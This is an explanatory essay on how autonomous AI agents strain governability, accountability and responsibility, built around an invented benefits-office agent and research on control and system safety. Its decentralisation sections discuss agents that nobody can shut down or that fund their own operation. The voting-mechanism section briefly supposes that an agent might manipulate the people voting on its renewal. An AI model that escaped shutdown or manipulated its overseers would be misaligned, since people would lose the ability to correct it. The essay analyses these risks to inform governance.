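# Governability, accountability and responsibility of sociotechnical AI systems, and why autonomous agents strain them

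## What a sociotechnical AI system is, and three questions to ask of it

When an organisation uses AI, people look for governability, accountability and responsibility. Governability concerns whether anyone can actually steer, correct or stop the system. Accountability concerns who must explain the system's conduct, to whom, and with what consequences. Responsibility concerns who has duties regarding the system before any harm occurs, and who deserves blame once it has done harm.

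In all three, "system" covers more than software. Researchers use the term *sociotechnical system* for technology, people and institutions that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone.

In an invented example, a city's benefits office decides claims with an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions of its own. The agent reads files, checks records and issues decisions on 200 claims an hour. A laboratory made its language model, a vendor built the agent around that model, and a contractor hosts it. After an update, the agent wrongly stops payments on 4% of claims, so eight households an hour, or 64 in an eight-hour day, lose money they are entitled to.

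The tempting question is what went wrong with the model. Possibly nothing did.

### Why the model is too small a unit

A model turns inputs into outputs, but it does not stop payments on its own. Under recital 97, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but are not AI systems by themselves. The Act does not define an AI agent, but the European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will count as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. The rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models therefore both apply to agents.

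In practice the line between model and system can be hard to find, and a company may try to use that to its advantage. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that the recognition algorithm was neutral machinery because it was separate from the database of embeddings (the numerical codes that represent faces). The company went on operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper acknowledges that this outcome was mostly due to differences in privacy law, so the case is poor evidence that the argument persuades anyone. But it clearly illustrates the argument, which considers the parts of a system separately so that each one looks harmless.

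The firms behind the benefits agent could argue the same way, and they may all be telling the truth. The laboratory can say that its model passes its tests, the vendor can say that the agent followed its instructions, and the contractor can say that the servers never went down.

Whether an AI system is fair depends on more than its model. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, discuss a hypothetical algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Computer scientists' measures of fairness conflict, so somebody must first decide which kind of unfairness matters most in this agency and which people most need protection from it. Even if they choose well, fairness also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding unjust accusations, and whether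 a citizen can object, submit further evidence or appeal to someone independent. An engineer could not learn any of this from the algorithm's code. The paper also mentions the closest real case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax agency used an AI system that wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories.

In the benefits office, the 4% may come entirely from the update. A wrongly stopped payment can mean a day's delay or a month without rent money, depending on how soon a caseworker notices the mistake and how quickly the appeals panel meets.

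Writing about AI agents has been slow to adopt a sociotechnical view. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, compared twenty surveys from 2025 and found that most concentrated on concepts, architectures and applications. When the surveys discussed ethics or governance, they did little to connect it to design decisions. Donta and colleagues were justifying a new survey of their own, and people doing that tend to find a gap. They argue that algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms jointly produce what an agent does.

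A wide system boundary takes in more parties that could be held accountable, but it doesn't settle which of them should be. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes how accountability dissolves when agentic systems sequence decisions about welfare, immigration or child protection. Designers, procurers, deployers and overseers all point to someone else, and none of them answers for the decisions as a minister answers for a department. Narrowing the boundary to the model would hardly help, since a model can't be held accountable.

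### The building blocks

Kudina and van de Poel start from a proposal that Kroes and colleagues made in 2006, before the current wave of AI, that a sociotechnical system has three building blocks: technologies, human agents and institutions. "Institutions" here means the social rules that enable and constrain how people deal with one another, not organisations. The statute that entitles people to benefits is an institution, and so is an unwritten habit among caseworkers of accepting whatever the agent decides, but the benefits office is not. Most institutions grow out of past dealings between people, but people can design some of them, such as operating instructions or insurance policies.

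The rules for one system may also come from different lawmakers. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* points out that Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament keeps control of data protection and medical device regulation for the AI those services use.

Two further building blocks apply to AI in particular. Van de Poel proposed them in 2020, arguing that AI, unlike older technology, is autonomous and interactive and can adapt to its surroundings. Older sociotechnical systems adapt only through the people in them. *Artificial agents* are non-human agents, without intentions, that adjust themselves in response to their environment. *Technical norms*, which Kudina and van de Poel call technical rules, regulate the interactions of artificial agents much as institutions regulate those of people. However, a caseworker who thinks an institutional rule is foolish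 can ignore it at some risk to her job, whereas a restriction in code blocks the action.

| Building block | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Technologies | the language model, the contractor's servers, the claims database |
| Human agents | caseworkers, the head of the office, the vendor's engineers, claimants |
| Institutions | benefits law, the contracts with the vendor and the contractor, appeal deadlines, the habit of accepting the agent's decisions |
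| Artificial agents | the agent that decides the claims |
| Technical norms | access permissions that let the agent read tax records but not change them |

The agent has its own row, although it could be classed as a technology, because it affects how well the system can be controlled. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that self-learning makes AI systems more prone to unintended consequences and harder to control than traditional sociotechnical systems. He also doubts that building moral reasoning into the agents would solve this, and thinks it may well lead to more unintended consequences.

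The description fits current agents only loosely. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) note in *Trustless Autonomy*, an interview study of agents on blockchains, that an agent built on a large language model runs on a fixed, pre-trained model. The agent stores bad experiences in memory, but they don't change the model. Much of the change in such an agent therefore comes from people who issue updates, as in the benefits office, and the rest comes from what the agent reads and stores.

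The boundary of a system is partly a matter of choice. Kudina and van de Poel observe that one can speak of the banking system of the world, a country, a single bank or one branch. A boundary around only the benefits office's staff and software would leave out the laboratory, the vendor and the contractor, one of which may be the only party able to undo the update.

### Autonomy and decentralisation

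An AI system is autonomous when it acts towards a goal without continuous human direction, even if people can still intervene. Hu and colleagues use a definition that allows for "higher powers" that can take control of an autonomous agent, and they reserve the word *sovereignty* for an agent whose decisions no higher power can override. The benefits agent is autonomous because it works through its 200 claims an hour without a person directing each step, though the contractor can still shut it down.

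Autonomy also comes in degrees. The EU's legal definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat as a separate element of the definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. ("Operator" more often means the person or organisation that runs an agent and can normally change or stop it.) The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without the user. It separates autonomy from capability, since a highly capable agent may still have to ask permission at every step.

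Some usage data support separating autonomy from capability. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that in the longest-running sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone had driven the rise, we would expect a jump with each new model, but the rise was smooth across releases. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The data cover only the extreme end of one product's use and were measured by its maker, but they fit the idea that autonomy is partly something people grant. In the benefits office, for example, someone chose to let the agent decide claims rather than only recommend decisions.

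Decentralisation concerns who controls an AI system. Hu and colleagues call AI decentralised when its computation, data and governance are spread across many independent computers that coordinate through consensus or cryptographic protocols, without relying on a single authority. Few real agents seem to meet that description in full. Based on thirteen interviews, they describe decentralisation as a spectrum. One interviewee, a manager at a decentralised-finance firm, said that neither the AI models nor the logic connecting them is on the blockchain, and the interactions happen on centralised platforms.

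Autonomous agents can be decentralised in two ways. In the first, many agents act in parallel, each under a known operator. Suppose neighbouring cities each run a benefits agent, and the agents exchange records on claimants who move house. A wrong entry in one city could then stop a payment in another. Each city can switch off its own agent, but working out which decision caused the harm may be slow and expensive. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites Tomašev and colleagues for the stronger claim that in a network of coordinating agents, responsibility spreads over so many decision points that tracing accountability to any one entity becomes practically impossible. This seems exaggerated for a handful of cities that keep decent logs, but it becomes more plausible as the network grows.

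An agent may instead run on infrastructure that no single party controls, which is the proper meaning of *decentralised agent*. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that run on blockchains (shared ledgers that many independent computers keep in agreement), inside sealed regions of a processor that the machine's owner can neither inspect nor alter, and on hardware that strangers are paid to provide. Not even the person who put a program on a blockchain can change or end it unless its code allows that. If the benefits agent ran this way, the office might know which agent had stopped the payments and who had launched it, and still be unable to stop the agent.

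Hu and Rong treat such agents as already emerging. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement as a near-term possibility. The assessments are compatible because an agent can run on machines that nobody controls and still depend on money that people send it.

### Three terms in one sentence

In the introduction to *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues describe a tension between infrastructure designed to make trust in people unnecessary and autonomous agents that are themselves unreliable. They write that this tension "fundamentally challenges" the governability, accountability and responsibility of sociotechnical AI systems. They cite an earlier paper by Hu, Rong and Janna Tay for governability, an article by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi for accountability, and Virginia Dignum's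 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* for responsibility.

They do not work out how governability, accountability and responsibility differ. Their glossary defines ten terms, including trust and sovereignty, but none of these three. In their table comparing centralised with decentralised agents, accountability lies with a human owner in the centralised case and is "diffused" in the decentralised one. The table has a separate row for the kill switch but none for responsibility. Under a single heading, they discuss agents that nobody can shut down, then who is liable, and then who is responsible.

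That is a small fault in a study of why people build these agents, but it would be a larger one in the benefits office. There are three separate questions there: who can roll back the update, who must explain the stopped payments to the claimants, and who should have tested the change before it went live. The answers may well be different organisations.

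## Governability: whether anyone can steer, correct or stop the system

Governability is the degree to which someone can actually steer, correct or stop a system. In the benefits office's case, it includes whether anyone can roll back the update. A contract may promise a rollback within the hour, but the office can't rely on that promise if the only engineer who knows how to do it is on a plane that night.

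Others use the word "governability" differently. Social scientists wrote about the governability of societies long before anyone applied the term to AI. Armed forces have since made it a design principle, and researchers on decentralised AI mostly use the term for a property that such AI lacks.

### Fisheries, armed forces and blockchains

*Interactive Governance and Governability* (Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues, 2008) defines governability as "the overall capacity for governance of any societal entity or system". Its examples come from fishing. A fishery's system-to-be-governed runs from the ecosystem to the consumer's plate, and its governing system includes companies and civic groups as well as ministries. The two affect each other through votes, protests, permits, partnerships and laws. Governability depends on both systems and their interactions, and Kooiman and colleagues complain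 that people too often treat it as a quality of the governors alone. Tropical coastal habitats, for instance, are generally more diverse and complex than temperate ones, so a ministry that manages one coast well may manage another badly.

On this view, the benefits agent would become harder to govern if the office laid off half its caseworkers or if claimants stopped bothering to appeal, even if the software stayed the same.

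The definition is so broad that it is hard to apply. Kooiman and colleagues also describe governability as a "governance status", and Kooiman calls it an overall quality in *Interactive governance and governability* (2016). Capacity, status and quality are different things, and in 2008 the group had not yet developed measures for any of them.

The military definition is much narrower. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, lists five principles, the last of which is "Governable". Under it, the department commits to engineering AI that fulfils its intended functions, with ways to detect and prevent unintended effects and to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said more simply in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical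 principles for using AI in war* that there has to be a way to switch the system off.

NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021, adding "appropriate human-machine interaction" and treating deactivation as only one of the steps people might take. Both definitions apply only to unintended behaviour. If the head of the benefits office had deliberately told the agent to stop one payment in 25, the agent would be doing what she intended, and this principle would give nobody a reason to intervene. NATO's separate principle of lawfulness might still provide one.

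NATO also lists governability separately from "Responsibility and Accountability", a principle that calls for clear human responsibility to ensure accountability. The Pentagon separates "Governable" from "Responsible" and has no principle called accountability. The separation makes sense because a commander can remain responsible for a drone that no longer responds to radio commands.

NATO (2024) repeated the six principles by name in its revised strategy of July 2024, without redefining them, and it applies them to autonomous systems too. The American position is less clear. The Pentagon now keeps its 2020 announcement in a historical collection. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that requires all existing AI guidance to align with it. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough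 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to remove. However, the unclassified text does not mention the 2020 principles or contain any instruction to build systems without an off switch.

Hu, Rong and Tay (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, focus on outside oversight, especially by regulators. According to Hu's summary of the paper, global reach, immutability and adaptive survival strategies make decentralised AI "ungovernable" in the conventional sense. In a successor paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) place systems on a spectrum from governable to ungovernable and deny that decentralised AI is ungovernable in any absolute sense. In their view, rules addressed to a person may fail while constraints built into the infrastructure still work.

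A claim that a system is governable is incomplete unless it specifies who can govern it. A smuggler's drone with a reliable off switch would satisfy the military definition, since its owner can deactivate it at any time, but a coastguard without access to the switch would rightly call it ungovernable.

### Four conditions for control

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, offers a more practical test of whether a party has control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she takes four conditions from control theory, the study of how to keep a process on course. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of how the process works, and a way to observe its current state.

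A thermostat meets all four conditions for control. Its goal is the set temperature, it acts by switching on the heater, and its thermometer measures the room's temperature. Its model is just the assumption, built into the wiring, that turning the switch on warms the room. If an electrician connects the switch to the air conditioner by mistake, then on a cold day the thermostat cools the room, the thermometer reads a lower temperature, and the cooling continues. The thermostat still has its goal, a working switch and a working thermometer, but it can't control the temperature because its model is wrong.

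In the benefits office the conditions can fail in less obvious ways.

The *goal* fails if managers aim only to clear 200 claims an hour. The faulty update doesn't slow the agent down, so the office still meets that target. A wrong payment counts as a deviation only if someone is aiming for correct payments.

The *means of acting* fails if caseworkers can see and report the wrongly stopped payments but have no permission to restore them or pause the agent.

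The *model* fails if the head of the office believes the update changed only the wording of letters. She may know the right goal, have an off switch on her desk and read every complaint, but she will blame the claims database and spend the afternoon having it checked while the agent keeps running.

*Observation* fails if the office's screens show whether the agent is running and how many claims it has decided, but not whether it decided them correctly. Households left without money then notice the fault before the office does.

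Leveson applies the same conditions to every level of a hierarchical control structure, from the machine up to the legislature. In an organisation, different people often meet different conditions. Claimants observe the error, the vendor's engineers understand it, the contractor can undo it, and the office has a duty to pay people correctly. Even though someone meets each of the four conditions, nobody controls the agent until the claimants' knowledge reaches the contractor, and it has to pass through people who may not respond.

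The Pentagon's governable principle covers most of these conditions, since intended functions supply a goal, detection requires observation, and deactivation is a means of acting. It leaves out a model of the system. Another of the 2020 principles, "Traceable", covers that by asking that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The Department of War's 2026 strategy makes that understanding harder to maintain. It calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and what an operator learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

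### What delay costs

A party can meet all four conditions and still act too late. For the benefits agent, the damage done before a stop is easy to calculate:

wrongful stops = decisions per hour × error rate × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

Suppose the office takes 6 hours to notice the fault, and the contractor takes another 2 to halt the agent. At 200 decisions an hour and a 4% error rate, the agent wrongly stops 64 payments over those 8 hours (200 × 0.04 × 8). Readers can change one or two of these numbers to see where improvement would help.

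| Situation | Decisions per hour | Error rate | Hours to notice | Hours to stop | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 200 | 4% | 6 | 2 | 64 |
| The contractor can stop the agent instantly | 200 | 4% | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| The office notices in half the time | 200 | 4% | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Errors are rarer but harder to spot | 200 | 0.5% | 62 | 2 | 64 |
| The agent works ten times as fast | 2,000 | 4% | 6 | 2 | 640 |

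A perfect off switch would spare only 16 of the 64 households, because most of the damage happens before anyone thinks of using it. A daily check of a sample of decisions might do more good here than a faster shutdown, though public argument about AI often focuses on whether a kill switch exists.

A lower error rate helps less than expected if it also makes the fault harder to notice. At 0.5%, the agent makes one wrongful stop an hour, which is easy to mistake for the usual few complaints. If the office then takes 62 hours to notice, the fault still affects 64 households.

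A faster agent can do more damage before people stop it, because they do not work any faster themselves. If the agent decided 2,000 claims an hour, the office and the contractor would have 48 minutes between them to notice the fault and stop the agent if they were to keep the damage to 64 households. A caseworker with the same error rate who decided five claims an hour would take 320 hours, or 40 working days, to wrong as many households.

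For simplicity, the calculation treats every wrongful stop as equally bad, assumes a constant error rate, and ends when the agent stops. At that point the 64 households still have no money, and somebody has to find and pay them. Stopping the agent also delays other claimants, because it was deciding 192 claims an hour correctly. An office that can only switch the agent off may therefore have good reasons to hesitate. If it could suspend just the power to stop payments while the agent continued its other work, it could act sooner, on a weaker suspicion.

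### Control without authority, and authority without control

A system is governable if someone can steer, correct or stop it, even if nobody does. If the contractor could roll back the update in five minutes but nobody asks it to, the agent is governable, though nobody is currently governing it.

The capacity to control a system can also be used for bad ends. An official who wants to cut spending could adjust the agent to reject doubtful claims, then watch the results closely and correct any drift towards generosity. The official would have excellent control, but the claimants would be worse off. Kooiman's idea of an overall "quality" for governance blurs this distinction between control and its ends. Leveson's conditions keep it clear because they require a controller to have a goal, but not necessarily a good one.

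Being able to control a system also doesn't give someone the right to control it. Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* draws on the distinction between authority and control in political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1999 work on state sovereignty. Krasner defines authority as "a mutually recognized right for an actor to engage in specific kinds of activities". Control may rest on force or technical means, without anyone recognising it as legitimate. A technician at the contractor who still has an old administrator password can stop the benefits agent, though nobody has given her the right to decide who gets paid. A court has the right to order a halt, but its order works only if somebody with control of the agent obeys it.

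Authority and control also affect each other over time. In Krasner's account, a long erosion of control can undermine a claim to authority. Kooiman and colleagues assume roughly the converse, that governing arrangements without a normative basis eventually become ineffective as well as illegitimate. Both claims are about human societies, where people can withdraw their cooperation. Technical controls depend less on cooperation, so illegitimate ones might last longer.

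### Who holds the switch

Making a system more governable gives more power to whoever can steer it. Anyone who distrusts that party has a reason to object to governability itself, and some people build decentralised AI because of this.

Fisheries have the same problem. Kooiman and colleagues cite Maarten Bavinck's research on the Coromandel Coast of India, where small-scale fishers and trawlers compete for the same sea. The government's Fisheries Department did much to shift the balance of power towards the trawlers, particularly while the trawler fleet was forming. It did not always take their side, partly because the small-scale fishers had many votes. A stronger department would have made the fishery more governable, but how the small-scale fishers fared would have depended on which side the department took at the time.

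The Pentagon raised the objection about AI in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted that the military not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon on 27 February to bar its contractors from commercial activity with the company. Anthropic sued. The Pentagon argued in a court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, that the company might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. The Pentagon thus saw a threat in a developer's ability to switch off its own model, which would count as a safeguard in other settings.

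Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied, in a statement to a federal appeals court, that it has no visibility into its models and no technical ability to shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. In Leveson's terms, Anthropic was denying that it could observe the models or act on them. A company can still influence a model by training it before delivery. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models first, though tests can miss things. Both the Pentagon's account and Anthropic's come from parties to a lawsuit.

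The two sides also disagreed about who had the authority to decide how the models were used, and establishing whether Anthropic had an off switch could not settle that. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports Pentagon officials' position that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. Anthropic wanted a say over uses that, by its own account, it could neither see nor stop. If Anthropic is right that it had no off switch, the models were still governable by the Pentagon, which could presumably turn them off, but not by Anthropic.

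The best reply to the objection is to accept that control is power and specify who may steer or stop the system, on what grounds, and who can overrule them. Hu and Rong, who want to govern decentralised AI through the rules of its infrastructure, recognise that this would give great power to the people who write those rules. They set four conditions on that power. It needs *legitimacy*, a source of authorisation that those subject to it can accept, and *contestability*, so that people can challenge and revise the rules. It also needs *transparency* about the rules' values and trade-offs as well as their code, and *non-domination*, which means that no group can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others. Hu and Rong concede that no existing proposal meets all four. Contestability is especially difficult on a blockchain, because the immutability that protects rules from government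 tampering also makes them hard for anyone else to fix.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) goes further and specifies a procedure. An agent runs on a licence for a limited amount of computing power, which expires unless the people the agent affects renew it. Supporters and objectors each contribute units of a special currency. The mechanism takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares the sum, so many small contributions can outweigh one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and one objector gives 36. The objector would win on plain totals, 36 to 20, but the formula gives the supporters (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 against 36, so the agent keeps running. Support must also reach a minimum level, which makes it harder for a small group to capture the vote. Outside evaluators also certify a safety limit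 that no amount of support can raise.

The procedure protects people well against a rich minority but much less well against a contented majority. Suppose 100 claimants contribute one unit each, 96 in favour of the benefits agent because it pays them promptly and 4 against because it wrongly stopped their payments. The formula gives the supporters 96² = 9,216 and the opponents 4² = 16. To match the supporters, each of the four would have to contribute 576 units, just after losing their income. Their protection therefore depends on the outside evaluators, who can also stop the agent.

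Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose effects are reversible and whose stakeholders form a definable group, and they doubt that a commercial platform would adopt it unless a regulator required it. They think the central open problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. For example, a benefits agent could win renewal by learning to settle the loudest objectors' claims first, without becoming any more accurate.

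## Dobbe's account: safety as a property of the whole system

When every part of the benefits office works and households still lose their money, the fault lies in how the parts interact. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, bases his account of AI safety on this idea. He draws on Leveson and on *system safety*, the engineering discipline that looks for hazards in a whole system and tries to design them out. He uses the terms "safety" and "control" rather than "governability", but much of his work is about the same thing.

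### What a specification leaves open

Before anyone can build the benefits agent, somebody has to write a *specification* that describes the agent's surroundings, what it can observe and do, and the objective it pursues. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe behaviour in a specification. Sometimes a standard exists but the agent hasn't learned it yet, which they call *normative uncertainty*. They use *normative indeterminacy* for cases where people have never agreed on a standard, so more data won't supply one.

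Suppose a law sets lower benefits for claimants who live with a partner. A boyfriend who stays one night a week doesn't live with the claimant, and one who stays seven nights does, but it is unclear how many nights it takes to count as living together. Philosophers call this the Sorites paradox, usually illustrated by asking which grain of sand's removal turns a heap into a non-heap. Dobbe and colleagues show that three philosophical views of such vagueness each favour a different kind of feedback.

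*Epistemicists* think there is a sharp boundary, perhaps at four nights, even if nobody knows where it is. This view suits researchers who want machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. The agent might study thousands of past decisions by caseworkers. Dobbe and colleagues object that the behaviour may be hard to observe, or that observing it may amount to surveillance. Here, somebody would have to count overnight visits.

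*Ontic incomparabilists* think that no amount of knowledge would give an objective reason to prefer one boundary to another. They tend to favour refusal, in which people reject the specification as unsuitable. For example, claimants might insist that no office should classify relationships by counting nights. Refusal can stop a bad rule, but the office still has to decide whom to pay.

*Semantic indeterminists* hold that the boundary lies wherever a community agrees to put it. The office could set the boundary at three nights and then check whether the rule treats different groups equitably. But somebody has to choose that number, and it may well be the vendor. Dobbe and colleagues point to the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which left some precise technical solutions to the provider's discretion.

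They want designers to collect all three kinds of feedback and to add *dissent*, an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Dissent challenges the agreement behind a specification. A claimant who appeals because her boyfriend stayed two nights, not three, accepts the rule and corrects a factual error. She would be dissenting if she said the rule punishes poor people for having relationships. An agent that learns from the results of appeals can use the first complaint but not the second.

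The term "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that none is better than, worse than or exactly equal to another. Dobbe and colleagues expect such choices throughout development. When people define the problem, they must include enough of those affected and still reach a decision. When they choose what the model represents, they may leave out something important, such as a stay in hospital, or include something they shouldn't, such as nationality. Then they have to check the agent against its written requirements and against what happens in real use, where the requirements may turn out to be wrong.

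Once the agent is running, Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able both to leave the system (*exit*) and to change it by speaking up (*voice*). A benefits claimant can't switch to another office, so for her, exit would have to mean something like a right to have a caseworker decide her claim. Without that right, she depends entirely on voice.

Dobbe and colleagues want to keep open the option of not building the system if people still disagree about what to model. That is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't tell the office what to do about the boyfriend, because without the system caseworkers would have to draw the line themselves. The framework is also purely conceptual, and Dobbe lists its lack of empirical grounding as a limitation in a later paper.

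### Hazards and constraints

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A single component can be reliable, but safety is *emergent*, meaning that it arises from how components, people and surroundings interact. Dobbe's example is crime-prediction software. Testing the model alone could not reveal the whole problem, because even if engineers remove a form of bias from its output, a police force that over-polices certain neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become the data for the next model.

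A designer who follows this approach starts with a *hazard*, a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. In the benefits office, one hazard is that an entitled household has no payment and no quick way to get it back. The designer then looks for technical, organisational or legal *constraints* that keep the system out of that state.

One candidate is a rule that a caseworker must confirm the agent's decisions. A single caseworker confirming all 200 decisions an hour would have 18 seconds for each, and would end up approving them without properly checking them. If she confirmed only the decisions to stop a payment, and there were 20 of those an hour, she would have three minutes for each and might catch mistakes. Dobbe cites critics who warn that human oversight can legitimise harmful systems while frontline staff take the blame for failures they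 couldn't control. Another of the seven lessons is that operator error is a product of the operator's working environment.

Leveson also recommends designing for error tolerance, so that people can see and reverse a mistake before it does unacceptable damage. The office could delay every stop by two working days. In the original example, the office took eight hours to notice the fault and halt the agent, so with this delay it could have cancelled all 64 wrongful stops before anyone missed a payment. But the delay would only help if the office told households about each decision immediately, because otherwise nobody would complain until the money failed to arrive.

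Three more lessons concern accidents. People who look for a single root cause tend to miss the conditions that made the accident possible. Even when an error is unlikely, a system still needs a safeguard for when it occurs. And software can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous. According to Leveson, most serious software accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes.

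Safeguards also weaken over time. A caseworker who has confirmed 500 stops without finding a mistake will probably read the next one less carefully, and a manager who is short of money may give her more to review. Leveson's sixth lesson is that this drift towards higher risk is predictable, so organisations can watch for it. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and channels through which staff can report problems.

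Dobbe also examines the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe assesses the system against the four conditions for control and writes that it used illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards against one. He argues that designers who had analyzed those consequences would have seen the need for legal protection and due process. This is plausible, though missing constraints are much easier to identify after a disaster.

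### From parliament to payment

Designers rarely control every condition that leads to an accident, so Dobbe also looks at the institutions around a system. These institutions form a hierarchy that system safety researchers call the *safety control structure*. Each level constrains the level below and needs feedback to know whether the constraints are working.

In the benefits office, the structure might look like this. Parliament passes a law that entitles households to payments and to an appeal. A ministry turns the law into rules and performance targets. The head of the office passes these on through instructions to caseworkers and a contract with the vendor. The vendor configures the agent, the caseworkers supervise it, and the agent pays claims or stops them. Information should travel the other way, from households to caseworkers, then to the head of the office, the ministry and parliament.

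Requirements get lost on the way down this structure if the law requires correct payments but the contract with the vendor covers only speed and uptime. Feedback gets lost on the way up if the appeals panel corrects each case but never tells the office or the vendor that dozens of cases have the same cause. The update bypasses the structure, because the vendor releases it and the contractor installs it without needing the office's approval.

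Dismissing a caseworker or retraining the model would repair none of this. The office could instead write an error limit into the contract, ask the panel for a weekly count of overturned decisions, and insist on testing each update on a sample of old claims. The test matters most because, if the office relied on the weekly count alone, 320 households could wrongly lose payments in a 40-hour week before anyone saw the figures.

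Whoever draws the control structure also decides whose losses count. An office that drew it without involving claimants might treat overpayment as the main hazard and wrongly stopped payments as an inconvenience. Dobbe acknowledges that methods from system safety "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and he wants vulnerable people to take part in these decisions. There is also a practical reason to include them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which cites Dobbe's chapter, notes that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI.

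### Vulnerabilities at two banks

Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, studied how organisations deal with such problems in practice. They first mapped how financial firms develop and run machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from data). Then they collected 24 vulnerabilities from the research literature and grouped them into eight dimensions. Finally, they interviewed 18 professionals, eleven from two Dutch banks and a supplier and seven from regulators and civil society groups.

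Bank A used models to detect financial crime. Its older, rule-based system had raised too many false alarms, so one model filtered them and another looked for suspicious behaviour the rules had missed. Analysts investigated the results. Bank B used a model to choose which customers should receive emails about investing.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | mistakes or gaps in the design of the whole process | Data scientists at Bank A described the model's inputs so technically that analysts had to write a translation document. |
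| Bias and error | wrong outputs, or error rates that differ between groups | A newer model at Bank A raised alerts that contained no transactions. |
| Interpretation | people misreading outputs or relying on them too much | The analyst who checked Bank B's model saw only customer numbers, which made its choices hard to understand. |
| Performative behaviour | people changing their conduct in response to a model | A representative of the Dutch central bank warned that criminals who understand a detection model can evade it. |
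| Adaptation | people using a system differently from the way its designers expected | Staff at Bank A made little use of some finished models, partly because they didn't trust them. |
| Dynamic change | changes in data, rules or the world | The stock market fall of March 2020 made Bank B's model unreliable. |
| Downstream impact | effects on other processes that use the output | Bank A found it hard to keep track of where staff used its models' outputs. |
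| Accountability | unclear answers about who answers for what | Bank B had not formally defined who was responsible for the model and its output. |

At Bank A, a new version of a model had to pass several governance checks, but the IT department could change the underlying data without any, even though this could directly affect the results. The data scientists therefore had to keep asking the IT department what it had changed. The benefits office has the same weakness, since an update can bypass the people who are supposed to be in control. Dobbe and Wolters add that a new model can pass automatic tests on technical grounds even when its users need to interpret its output differently. The standard remedy in system safety is a *management of change* procedure, in which people look for new hazards before a significant change goes live.

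Safeguards can also conflict. Data scientists at Bank A wanted to test their models for bias, but the bank understood privacy rules to prevent testing for ethnic bias. You can't easily check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently if you may not record who belongs to them. Removing ethnicity from the inputs doesn't rule out bias, since other data can act as a proxy for it.

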